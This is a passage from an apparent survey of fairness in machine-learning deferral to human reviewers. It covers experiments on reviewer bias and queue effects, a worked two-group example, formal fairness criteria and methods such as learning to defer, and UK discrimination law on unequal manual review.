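In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the three tasks with language models instead of human participants. Two of the researchers, including Cresswell, had worked on the original experiment. Language models were much cheaper, costing as little as one dollar for 60,000 answers, so the researchers could compare five ways of building lists and add a fourth task, predicting people's incomes, with groups defined by race.

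In the follow-up, equalizing coverage again made the benefit less equal in all three tasks, though the amounts differed. For biographies, the measure rose from 1.12 to 1.33 with people but only from 1.07 to 1.08 with a language model. For recordings, it rose from 1.01 to 1.28 with people and from 1.11 to 1.79 with a model. A language model is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. The agreement on direction also gives only limited support for using models as substitutes for people, since three matches out of three would happen by chance one time in eight.

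Across the four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal list lengths and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. This adds some support for equalized set size, but each trend is based on only five methods.

Liu and colleagues also propose a more practical way to make list lengths similar. Their preferred method sorts the possible answers, not the people, into clusters of similar difficulty and gives each cluster its own cut-off. The same cut-offs apply to every group, so the operator does not need to know anyone's race or gender. This method often gave a good balance between helpfulness and equal benefit. Another method, which limits the length of the lists, gave the most equal benefit for photographs and biographies but helped less. Equal benefit is a poor goal on its own because lists that helped nobody would also benefit every group equally.

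### What the queue contains

The mix of cases in a queue can also affect the reviewer's judgement. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people's accuracy on smooth galaxies was 17 percentage points lower when these made up nine tenths of the queue than when they made up one tenth. The pictures came from the same two collections in every condition, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the result.

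Research on airport screening and mammography would suggest the opposite, because people who search for rare things tend to miss them. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the unbalanced queues, the more times in a row participants had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so the explanation is tentative.

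Deferral can produce such a queue. In a test on tweets, Pesenti and colleagues removed many examples of the most common category from the training data. That category's share of the deferred tweets then rose from about half to about nine tenths.

If a platform defers many comments about Muslims and nearly all of them are harmless, a moderator who approves dozens in a row might start to see abuse that isn't there. Some commenters would then have their comments wrongly removed as well as delayed. This is speculative, because the experiment used galaxies and online volunteers who got no feedback. Professional moderators may already expect most of their cases to be alike. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, which would be easy to try.

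### Who the moderators are

When people disagree about what is abusive, the outcome also depends on who reviews the comment. *Whose Judgments Count?* uses ratings by 16,221 Americans of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, women had an estimated 33 per cent chance of wanting removal, compared with 30 per cent for men. The estimate was 33 per cent for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and 31 per cent for others.

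In the main simulation, each team had 20 moderators, and one randomly chosen member decided on each comment. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5 per cent when 10 per cent of the moderators were men, and by 12 per cent when 90 per cent were men. When teams matched Reddit's moderators in gender, age and education, the reduction was 12.1 per cent for women and 15.0 per cent for men. When teams matched the American population, it was 17.5 per cent for women and 14.9 per cent for men.

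A pool of moderators that matched the population did not protect lesbian, gay and bisexual users as well as other users. When few moderators belonged to this group, the reduction was about 10 per cent for its members and 18 per cent for other users. The gap closed only when the group made up about 40 per cent of the moderators. When five moderators voted on each comment, the share needed rose to about 70 per cent, probably because a minority is easily outvoted. Black users also got less protection than users from other racial groups under almost every mix of moderators.

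These figures measure only what readers gain from removals and do not count wrongly removed posts, so a team could do well by deleting too much. The raters were also not professional moderators following a platform's rules. The simulation is good evidence that the choice of reviewers can change which users benefit, but not of how large the effect is on a real platform. The collection contained unusually many disputed comments, which makes it more like a queue of deferred cases than ordinary posts. However, the simulated moderators reviewed every comment, and no program chose which ones to defer.

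### When people improve on an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

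It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped. A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct without being worse at judging risk, and nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

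Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

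On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 69 per cent estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar years of experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a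 serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

Angelova and colleagues also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so choosing reviewers for their accuracy does not have to make decisions less equal.

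These results may not apply directly to deferral. The judges saw a recommendation in every case and chose when to depart from it, whereas a deferring system would send them only the cases in which its confidence was low. Human judgment might improve decisions more in those cases. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer with time to question the defendant or check the facts might do better, but the defendant might have to spend that time in jail.

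## Formal criteria for a fair deferral policy

Some fairness criteria for deferral measure how often people wait for a reviewer, others measure mistakes in automated cases, and one measures mistakes in final decisions, including those made by reviewers. A policy can therefore satisfy one criterion and badly fail another. In the formulas below, *a* is any group, *Y* is the right answer in a case and *Ŷ* is the decision.

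### Extending the two-group example

The invented example with groups A and B shows how much the criteria differ. Group A has 9,000 members, group B has 1,000, and review takes ten days. A single threshold deferred 10 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B. Suppose the operator can set B's deferral rate separately and always defers the least certain cases first. Group A still has 10 per cent deferred and 2 per cent of its automated decisions wrong.

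| Share of B deferred | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in B's automated cases | 12% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| Reviews needed for A and B together | 900 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| B's average wait | none | 1 day | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| B's final error rate if reviewers are wrong 5% of the time | 12% | 8.6% | 5.75% | 3.5% |
| B's final error rate if reviewers are wrong 15% of the time | 12% | 9.6% | 8.25% | 8.5% |

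When a quarter of B's cases are deferred, the system gets 45 of the other 750 wrong. Reviewers who are wrong 5 per cent of the time add 12.5 mistakes on the 250 deferred cases, which gives a final error rate of 5.75 per cent. If they are equally accurate on A's deferred cases, A's final error rate is 2.3 per cent.

If reviewers are wrong 15 per cent of the time on B, raising the deferral rate from 25 to 50 per cent no longer helps. It sends 250 more people to review. The system would have got 35 of their cases wrong, and the reviewers get 37.5 wrong. Those people wait ten days for decisions that are slightly worse on average.

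### Equal deferral rates

The simplest criterion requires the system to defer the same share of every group:

P(deferred | group *a*) is the same for every group *a*.

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, designed a method that lets the operator fix each group's deferral rate in advance, and in their experiments they gave men and women the same rate. Requiring equal deferral rates protects people from waiting more often because of their group, and it is easy to check because nobody needs to know the right answers.

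In the example, the operator would have to lower B's deferral rate to 10 per cent. This would spare 150 people a ten-day wait, but the error rate in B's automated cases would rise from 6 to 9 per cent. If reviewers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, B would get 28 or 29 more wrong final decisions, or one for about every 53 days of waiting saved. That might be acceptable for small loans, but few patients with a suspicious mole would agree to it.

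The criterion works worst when the system is much less accurate for one group. Jones and colleagues proved that the system must then defer that group more often than others to reach the same accuracy for it. Schreuder and Chzhen add that an operator may want to defer more members of a disadvantaged group so that more of them get a human decision.

### Equal accuracy in automated cases

A second approach ignores waiting and compares how reliable the unreviewed decisions are:

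P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | decided by the system, group *a*) is the same for every group *a*.

The "Robin Hood" benchmark of Jones and colleagues comes as close to equal selective accuracy as a system's total number of mistakes allows. Equal selective accuracy protects people from confident errors. In the example, the operator would have to defer half of B to reach 98 per cent selective accuracy in both groups, which would take 1,400 reviews instead of 1,150. But if reviewers are wrong 15 per cent of the time on B, its final error rate would be 8.5 per cent, which is nearly four times A's and slightly higher than if only a quarter of B were deferred.

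*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses deferral to make four measures equal across groups in the automated cases: how often a positive prediction is right, how often a negative prediction is right, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Without deferral, equalising all four is generally impossible. Suppose half of one group of defendants would reoffend but only a fifth of another. In both groups, a program flags 90 per cent of those who would reoffend and 10 per cent of those who would not. A flag is then right 90 per cent of the time in the first group but 69 per cent in the second.

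Their method defers people until those remaining in both groups have the same mix of risk scores. It requires scores that are well calibrated within each group. Suppose that of every 100 people, group C has 50 with a low score and 50 with a high score, while group D has 30 and 70. The operator can equalise all four measures by deferring 20 low scorers from C and 20 high scorers from D, which leaves 30 low and 50 high scorers in each group. Deferring about 29 low scorers from C and nobody from D would also work, as would deferring 40 high scorers from D and nobody from C.

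Canetti and colleagues tested these options on the COMPAS records of American defendants. They equalised the four measures by deferring only white defendants, by deferring only African American defendants, and by deferring equal shares of both. Equality in automated cases is therefore possible even when one group, whichever it is, does all the waiting. The method also defers some people whose scores are fairly certain, because it is designed to balance the groups rather than to catch mistakes. The equality may not survive review, because the groups return to their original mix once the deferred people are counted again. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process cannot equalise all four measures.

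Schreuder and Chzhen equalise the share of favourable decisions instead. This is statistical parity, which they call demographic parity, applied only to the cases that the system decides:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | decided by the system, group *a*) is the same for every group *a*.

Requiring equal approval rates among automated decisions is meant to prevent one group from getting fewer approvals, but an operator can meet this requirement by deferring cases without changing anyone's result. If the system would approve 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the operator can defer 20 of the women it would refuse. Approvals then make up half of the automated decisions for both sexes. If reviewers refuse all 20 women, the final approval rates are still 50 and 40 per cent, and those women have waited longer for the same refusal. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes accurate and fair treatment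 of deferred cases. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) avoids this particular problem by dividing a group's approvals by all its members, deferred or not.

### Equal deferral given the true outcome

Yin and colleagues also consider a criterion that compares people whose true outcomes are the same:

P(deferred | *Y* = *y*, group *a*) is the same for every group *a*, for each outcome *y*.

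In lending, applicants who would repay must have to wait at the same rate in every group, and the same must hold separately for applicants who would default. This prevents a lender from approving creditworthy members of one group immediately while making equally creditworthy members of another wait.

The criterion allows unequal overall deferral rates if they result from a different mix of outcomes. For example, a skin program may defer malignant lesions more often than benign ones, as long as each of the two rates is the same for every skin type. It would then defer a larger share of lesions in a group with more cancer and still satisfy the criterion. A program that confidently called every cancer on dark skin benign would fail, as long as the test included enough cancers.

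Requiring equal deferral rates across groups for each true outcome can mislead because the criterion does not count mistakes. A system that defers 10 per cent of groups A and B for each true outcome meets it exactly, even if the system gets 9 per cent of B's automated cases wrong and 2 per cent of A's. The true outcome may also be unavailable. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can check the criterion only on people who got loans. Yin and colleagues show that adding this criterion to their other requirements raises the overall error rate, since it leaves the system fewer policies to choose from.

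### Scores that mean the same in every group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, make a demand on the system's internal representation of a case, Φ(*X*), from which it computes its answer. Under "sufficiency",

P(*Y* = 1 | Φ(*X*), group *a*) is the same for every group *a*.

Once the system has processed an application, knowing the applicant's group would not improve the prediction. The system's output can then be converted into a score that is calibrated within each group.

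Bu and colleagues prove that with such a score, raising the threshold never reduces any group's selective accuracy, because it removes the cases with the lowest chance of being right and so raises the average chance among the rest. A calibrated system that picks the more likely answer is also right at least half the time in every group. Deferral did the most harm in the analysis by Jones and colleagues to groups with accuracy below 50 per cent, and such groups cannot occur under a system like this.

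Sufficiency does not make error rates equal. With a threshold of 0.90, A's automated cases might have an average score of 0.98 and B's an average of 0.94. The system would then get 2 per cent of A's automated cases wrong and 6 per cent of B's, even though a given score meant the same probability of being correct in both groups.

Calibration does not require scores to be informative. Suppose 70 per cent of B's members would repay a loan, but the system has so little data on them that it gives each one a score of 0.70. If 70 per cent of the members of A with that score would also repay, the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But the system defers everyone in B, including applicants it could easily approve with better data.

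### Whether deferral makes a group's decisions worse

Some criteria compare a group with itself instead of with other groups. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, propose "monotonic selective risk", which requires that no group's error rise as the system defers more cases. They study systems that predict a number, such as a patient's medical costs. Let *f*(*X*) be the prediction and *g*(*X*) its estimated uncertainty, and suppose the system decides only when the uncertainty is at most *τ*. A group's error is then

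MSE(*τ*, *a*) = E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))² | *g*(*X*) ≤ *τ*, group *a*],

and the criterion requires MSE(*τ*, *a*) ≤ MSE(*τ*′, *a*) for every group whenever *τ* < *τ*′. For classifiers, the same idea means that the error rate in a group's automated cases must never rise as the confidence threshold goes up.

Ordinary systems can fail this test. Using insurance data, Shah and colleagues found that deferring more cases made predictions of medical costs more accurate for women, who were the majority, and less accurate for men. An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose the outcome depends on two numbers describing each person, both between 0 and 1. Outcomes vary more when the second number is large in the majority, which is 90 per cent of the population, and when it is small in the minority. A single estimate of uncertainty mostly follows the majority, so the system defers people with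 a large second number. In the minority, these are the people whose outcomes are easiest to predict, so the system keeps the harder cases.

When Shah and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the first fact alone, deferral helped both groups, though the overall error rose slightly. They also prove that sufficiency guarantees the criterion. A weaker condition also guarantees it, namely that among people with the same internal representation, the average outcome and its variance are the same in every group.

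The criterion protects a group from a policy that improves the average while harming that group, but it can also accept harmful policies and reject ones that could help. B's automated error rate falls at every step of the example, from 12 to 9, 6 and 2 per cent, so the policy passes for B even when less accurate reviewers make the last step harmful. A fall from 12 to 11.9 per cent would also pass, however large the gap between groups. The criterion rejects deferral for group R in the earlier example, which lowered selective accuracy but also more than halved the number of mistakes the system made.

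The "no harm" criterion of Yin and colleagues makes a single comparison, between the automated cases and the same system without deferral:

P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y* | decided by the system, group *a*) ≤ (1 + *η<sub>a</sub>*) *e<sub>a</sub>*,

where *e<sub>a</sub>* is the group's error rate when the system decides every case and *η<sub>a</sub>* is a tolerance, which is zero in the strict version. This stops an operator from making groups more equal by reducing the accuracy of one of them. But "no harm" is a misleading name, because the formula leaves out both waiting and reviewers' mistakes. With a quarter of B deferred, the automated error rate is 6 per cent, well below the 12 per cent without deferral. If reviewers got 40 per cent of the deferred cases wrong, B's final error rate would be 14.5 per cent. The policy would satisfy the criterion and leave B with more wrong decisions as well as a wait.

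### Equal final outcomes

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, include the reviewer's decisions in the criterion. If *s* is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it decides, the final decision is

*Ŷ* = (1 − *s*) × (system's decision) + *s* × (reviewer's decision).

They apply "equalised odds" to this final decision, which means that

P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y* | *Y* = *y*, group *a*) is the same for every group *a*, for each outcome *y*.

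False positive and false negative rates must be the same in every group, no matter who made the mistakes. Of the criteria here, this one comes closest to what people experience at the end of the process.

This criterion still leaves out the wait, and an operator can satisfy it by making one group worse off. Overall error can serve as a rough substitute for the two separate rates. With half of B deferred and reviewers wrong 5 per cent of the time, final error rates are 3.5 per cent for B and 2.3 per cent for A. Deferring more of B cannot close the gap, because reviewers' mistakes alone would affect at least 2.5 per cent of B, which is more than A's total. But the operator could defer fewer members of A until A's rate also reached 3.5 per cent. That would add 108 wrong decisions in A without helping anyone in B.

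The criterion also requires a good estimate of the reviewers' error rate, which can change with the policy. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, a queue of mostly smooth galaxies reduced people's accuracy on those galaxies by ten percentage points, the same as the difference between the two kinds of reviewer in the table. An operator who measured a 5 per cent reviewer error rate while deferring a quarter of B, and then deferred half, would expect a final error rate of 3.5 per cent. If the new queue made reviewers ten points less accurate, the final rate would be 8.5 per cent.

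### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues also changed how the system decides which cases to pass on. Older methods charge a fixed cost for every deferral. "Learning to defer" replaces it with the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes in that particular case, so training minimises the sum over all cases of

(1 − *s*) × (cost of the system's mistake) + *s* × (cost of the reviewer's mistake).

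An operator can add a fixed penalty for each review. The new method differs from the old one only when reviewers are more accurate on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma without pigment, which a program often misses. If the doctor misses it even more often, it may be better to let the program decide despite its uncertainty.

By the same reasoning, if reviewers are biased against a group, the system should pass them fewer of its members. In one test on the COMPAS records, Madras and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a second program that had data on whether each defendant later committed a violent offence. They then made this reviewer unreliable by reversing 30 per cent of its decisions about defendants below the average age. A system trained to defer sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best such systems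 were more accurate than either the simulated reviewer or a program that decided every case, without reducing accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

These results depend on simulated reviewers, whose mistakes are simpler than those of real people. They also show why a count of reviews can be misleading. Younger defendants got fewer reviews because the reviewer treated them badly, and their decisions were more accurate as a result. In a real court, the system would be denying a human decision to the people reviewers treat worst, when it might be better to replace or retrain the reviewers.

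### Separate thresholds and penalties

The most direct way to enforce a criterion is to give each group its own thresholds. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that this is the most accurate policy if the operator fixes the deferral rates and wants groups to receive equal shares of favourable decisions in automated cases. For each group, the system defers people whose scores fall within a band, approves those above it and refuses those below it. The equal-shares requirement determines where the band lies, and the band's width depends on both that requirement and the deferral rates.

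The operator can set these bands from each group's scores, without knowing the right answers. The resulting deferral rates are less precise for small groups. With 9,000 records from A and 1,000 from B, the guaranteed margin of error is about three times as wide for B. In a test on 1,000 German credit records, deferring only 1 per cent of applicants kept the original accuracy and made approvals considerably more equal between men and women. The results varied a lot between random splits of the data.

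Separate thresholds require the operator to know each person's group and to treat people with the same score differently, which the law may forbid. Adding a penalty during training can avoid both problems. Training then minimises mistakes plus a multiple of some measure of unfairness, and needs group labels only for the training examples. Madras and colleagues penalise differences in final false positive and false negative rates. A penalty discourages unfairness but does not guarantee that it stays below a particular limit. Schreuder and Chzhen also object that the operator cannot tell in advance how many cases the finished system will defer.

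Bu and colleagues enforce sufficiency with a penalty. They train a separate predictor for each group on the same internal representation, then run each example through its own group's predictor and through the predictor of a randomly chosen group. The penalty grows with how much better the first predictor performs than the second. If the representation already contains everything relevant about the group, the predictors agree and the penalty is zero.

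Bu and colleagues tested the sufficiency penalty on census data from which they had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gap between the sexes in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) fell from 22 to 2 percentage points with the penalty and to 12 with Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 93 to 89 per cent with the penalty and to 91 per cent with Group DRO. On chest X-rays, the penalty reduced the gap from 6 to 3 points without any loss of accuracy. Because Bu and colleagues created the shortage of high earners themselves, the census result shows what the method can do in a severe case but not how much accuracy it would usually lose.

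### Integer programming

Yin and colleagues set firm limits instead of penalties. They start with a trained classifier and use integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. For each training example, the program chooses whether to defer it and, if not, whether to reverse the classifier's answer. It minimises mistakes while limiting the gap between groups, each group's deferral rate and any loss of accuracy within a group.

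Reversals are necessary because deferral sometimes cannot close a gap alone. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the classifier approves 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another, and the operator may defer at most 10 per cent of each. Deferring only approvals in the favoured group would reduce its approval rate to 60 per cent. To bring the gap down to 10 points, the system would also have to turn 20 approvals out of every 100 people in that group into refusals. (The example leaves accuracy aside, whereas the full method would check that these changes did not add too many mistakes.)

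They also calculate how much deferral equal approval rates require. Suppose the share of qualified people is 30 points higher in one group than in the other, and the classifier misclassifies 10 per cent of each group. If approval rates may differ by at most 5 points and neither group may lose accuracy, the system has to defer at least 5.6 per cent of the more qualified group. If the rates may differ by 10 points, it does not have to defer anyone. In this case the waiting falls on the more qualified group, while most research on deferral is about the opposite problem.

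The integer program needs the correct answer for each case, so it cannot handle new cases. Yin and colleagues therefore train two neural networks to imitate its choices, one for deferral and one for reversals. On the COMPAS records, the reversal network matched only 76 to 89 per cent of the program's choices, even on the training data. The finished system sometimes slightly reduced a group's accuracy, which the integer program does not allow. Yin and colleagues did not test the system with human reviewers.

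### A method that does not need group labels in use

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method for clinics that do not record a patient's group or do not want to use it. The method needs group labels during training, but not for new patients.

The method first trains a shared network on images from all patients, with extra weight on difficult images and on groups whose errors differ most from the average. It then adds a separate classifier for each group, such as one for men and one for women. Finally, it trains a "gating" network that chooses one or more classifiers, a clinician, or both for each new image. Another network turns the chosen answers into a single diagnosis. The operator sets the minimum share of work that the AI does.

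The gating network does not have to identify the patient's group correctly. In a test on skin images in which clinicians handled about half the work, the network sent roughly 30 per cent of the remaining images to the classifier for the other sex. This did little damage because each classifier was somewhat better on its own sex but adequate on the other.

Averaged over all levels of clinician involvement, the new method's AUROC on the skin images was 0.976, compared with 0.940 for a system using a fairness penalty like that of Madras and colleagues. On mammograms the difference was smaller, 0.929 against 0.920. The new method also scored higher on a version of AUROC that penalizes gaps between groups. But the clinicians were simulated, and on the skin images they were right 98 per cent of the time and made their mistakes at random. Real doctors make more mistakes on hard cases and may be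 less accurate for some groups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also acknowledge that they tested only two groups at a time, such as white and non-white patients.

### Limits on review time

All these policies draw on the same limited pool of reviewers. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the best possible deferral rule under several constraints at once, such as a fairness criterion and a limit on the number of reviews. On the COMPAS records and American income data, its method kept to the constraints better than earlier methods did. Some other methods have no fairness constraint, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* acknowledges that its own method lacks one.

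A limit on the number of reviews still does not account for how long people wait. Raising B's deferral rate from 25 to 50 per cent increases total reviews by about 22 per cent. Without more staff, the wait could grow beyond ten days for everyone in the queue, including the 900 members of A. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to reviewers who have a backlog, and counts the cost of both keeping cases waiting and reviewing them. An operator using this approach could give more weight to a day's delay for people it would harm more.

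### Whether deferral that follows difficulty is unfair

Operators can defend unequal deferral rates by pointing out that some groups have harder cases. In *Knowing When to Defer*, three programs that predict pupils' results deferred about a fifth of their predictions to a teacher, and they deferred more for older pupils than for younger ones. The paper makes this defense, attributing the age difference to harder mathematics.

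Other results in the paper cast doubt on that explanation. In a simple linear analysis, question difficulty explained at most 1.5 per cent of the variation in the programs' reducible uncertainty. Total uncertainty was lower on average for harder questions, because the programs could confidently predict failure. Neither result is decisive, since the programs chose which predictions to defer using a different measure, the variation between repeated runs. The paper does not compare younger and older pupils on equally difficult questions, which would be a better test.

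The programs deferred to teachers least often for the weakest quarter of pupils, at 16 to 17 per cent. The paper treats this as reassuring because the programs do not hand weak pupils to teachers by default. But the low rate could also mean that the programs often predict failure with high confidence, which the researchers also warn about. Accuracy was about 72 per cent without deferral and rose by only 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points with it, so roughly a quarter of the predictions that no teacher saw were still wrong. A weak pupil given easier questions because of a confident but mistaken prediction could miss a chance to progress, and no teacher would know. The researchers have not measured whether deferral helps pupils learn or how much work it makes for teachers, so it is unclear whether the older pupils' higher deferral rate is a burden or an advantage.

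Even when difficulty explains a difference in deferral rates, it matters whether the cases are hard for everyone or only for the system. OpenAI's service correctly classified the same question about the time in English and Swahili, but its confidence was much lower in Swahili, although the question was no harder for a person who speaks Swahili. That difficulty came from the system, and the company that built it is better able to reduce it than the people who have to wait. A blurred photograph is hard for everyone, so a group with more blurred photographs would have a higher deferral rate under almost any careful policy. But the clinic may still be responsible if it gives that group worse cameras.

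A higher deferral rate is easiest to defend when experts also find the group's cases harder and reviewers still get more of them right than the system would. In the example, reviewers who are wrong 5 per cent of the time meet the second condition for B's deferred cases as a whole, even when half the group is deferred. Reviewers who are wrong 15 per cent of the time also meet it for those 500 cases as a whole, since the system would get 22 per cent of them wrong, but they fail it for the last 250. An operator therefore has to check the condition on the cases each threshold change adds, not on the queue's average.

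## Legal analysis of unequal deferral

A deferral policy can satisfy a formal fairness criterion and still be unlawful. Sargeant and colleagues use the example of a bank to examine when such a policy might count as discrimination in the United Kingdom. They cite no court or regulator decision on unequal manual review, so their conclusions are predictions about how courts would apply general principles to it.

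Britain's main discrimination law, the Equality Act 2010, covers anyone who provides a service to the public, including lenders and social media companies. It prohibits discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, sex, disability and religion. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without enough justification.

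### Direct discrimination

A bank would find a claim of direct discrimination hard to defeat, because good motives and reasons are no defence, apart from a few narrow exceptions in the Act. But the claimant would first have to connect the confidence threshold to a protected characteristic, and the threshold is not based explicitly on race or sex.

One way to prove direct discrimination is to show that low confidence is a proxy for the protected characteristic. British courts have traditionally required an "exact correspondence" between the two. In a 1990 case, a council let people of state pension age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination because the pension age itself differed by sex. A confidence threshold is a much looser proxy. In the two-group example, where the system defers 10 per cent of A and 25 per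 cent of B, three quarters of B are not deferred, and 900 of the 1,150 people who are deferred belong to A.

Sargeant and colleagues note that courts have sometimes been flexible about this requirement, and that some legal scholars want a broader test for machine learning. The claim would be strongest if the program used sex or race as an input, or could infer either from titles, postcodes or attendance at a single-sex school. If old lending records led such a program to rate women's repayment as harder to predict, it could defer women because of their sex.

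The claimant must also show less favourable treatment. The paper argues that waiting is enough, because British courts already accept procedural delay, extra scrutiny and lost opportunities as legal detriments. A deferred applicant loses the speed and consistency of an automated approval. This is convincing for an applicant the program would have approved, but one it would have refused has a weaker complaint, since review may be their only chance of a loan.

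Finally, the claimant must show that the characteristic caused the treatment. The usual test is whether the person would have avoided the detriment without the characteristic. Sargeant and colleagues think a bank would probably have a case to answer if statistics showed that belonging to the group materially raised the chance of deferral. In the example, 250 members of B are deferred, but only 100 would be at A's rate, so the higher rate accounts for 60 per cent of B's deferrals.

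However, a court would compare the claimant with someone in the same circumstances. If the program does not use sex, directly or through a close substitute, a man and a woman with the same credit file get the same confidence score and the same wait. The difference in deferral rates then looks more like evidence of indirect discrimination, which the paper also expects to be easier to prove.

### Noisier credit records

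A claim of indirect discrimination needs evidence that the threshold affects a protected group more than others. For the credit case, Sargeant and colleagues draw on *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of mortgage applicants in the United States. It combined the credit records of 50 million people with data on their homes, lenders and social characteristics. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

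Blattner and Nelson found that the credit score VantageScore 3.0 predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks borrowers who repay above those who default, was 7 to 9 per cent lower for these groups. Using a model of lenders' decisions, they estimated that the random error in scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. They calculated that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in approval rates.

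Better software would do little to fix this. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training narrowed the gap in accuracy much, even with advanced methods and hundreds of facts from each credit file. The contents of the files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. The problem can also sustain itself, because people who cannot get credit have less chance to build the record that would help them get it later.

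Noisier scores do not always lead to more deferrals. A program that gives every member of a group the group's average chance of repaying will defer all of them if that average is below the threshold. But if the average is 95 per cent and the threshold is 90 per cent, it defers nobody and approves everyone, including the 5 per cent who will not repay. Blattner and Nelson's figures measure how well scores predict default, not how often lenders send applications to staff. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that a claimant would need evidence about the specific practice in dispute, which would normally mean the bank's own deferral rates for each group.

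### Indirect discrimination

Courts assess indirect discrimination in three steps. The claimant first identifies a "provision, criterion or practice". A rule that defers every case below a threshold clearly qualifies.

The second step is to show that the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. If a bank defers members of one ethnic group more often, they wait longer on average and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. But Sargeant and colleagues accept that human review can also help, as it did for B when reviewers were more accurate than the program, and that whether deferral disadvantages a group depends on the facts of each case. A court might still treat the ten-day wait as a disadvantage and consider the better decisions later, when it assesses the bank's justification.

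People outside the protected group can also bring a claim if the same rule puts them at the same disadvantage. Some of the 900 deferred members of A might therefore be able to challenge a threshold that is unlawful because of its effect on B.

In the third step, the bank can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. More accurate lending would probably count as such an aim, but the bank would also have to show that deferral is suitable and reasonably necessary for achieving it, and that no less discriminatory alternative would work as well. Sargeant and colleagues expect banks to fail to show this, because the harm to protected groups may outweigh the gain in accuracy and because showing the reviewer the prediction with a warning may be a less discriminatory alternative.

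They say in their introduction that withholding uncertain predictions is not a lawful solution, but in their conclusion they claim only a risk of unlawful discrimination. The second claim fits their argument better, because proportionality depends on figures they do not have. In the two-group example, if reviewers were accurate, equal deferral rates would save B waiting time but cause more wrong decisions. A bank could then reasonably argue that equal rates would not achieve the same aim. If reviewers made more mistakes than the program would have, the bank could not justify the wait by a gain in accuracy.

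The length of the wait would matter too. If a bank took ten days over a review it could finish in two, it would have trouble showing that the other eight were necessary. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the disadvantage without adding mistakes, so a court might consider it a better alternative than changing what reviewers see.

### Selective friction

Sargeant and colleagues prefer an alternative called selective friction, in which the reviewer still sees an uncertain prediction, with its confidence value as a warning to slow down and think.

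The claim that showing reviewers the prediction discriminates less than withholding it is hard to support from the design alone. The same threshold selects the same people, so a bank would still flag members of B more often than members of A. Those flagged would still get a slower decision and extra scrutiny, which the paper treats as legal detriments when the prediction is withheld. Any legal advantage therefore has to come from reviewers making better or more equal decisions when they see the prediction.

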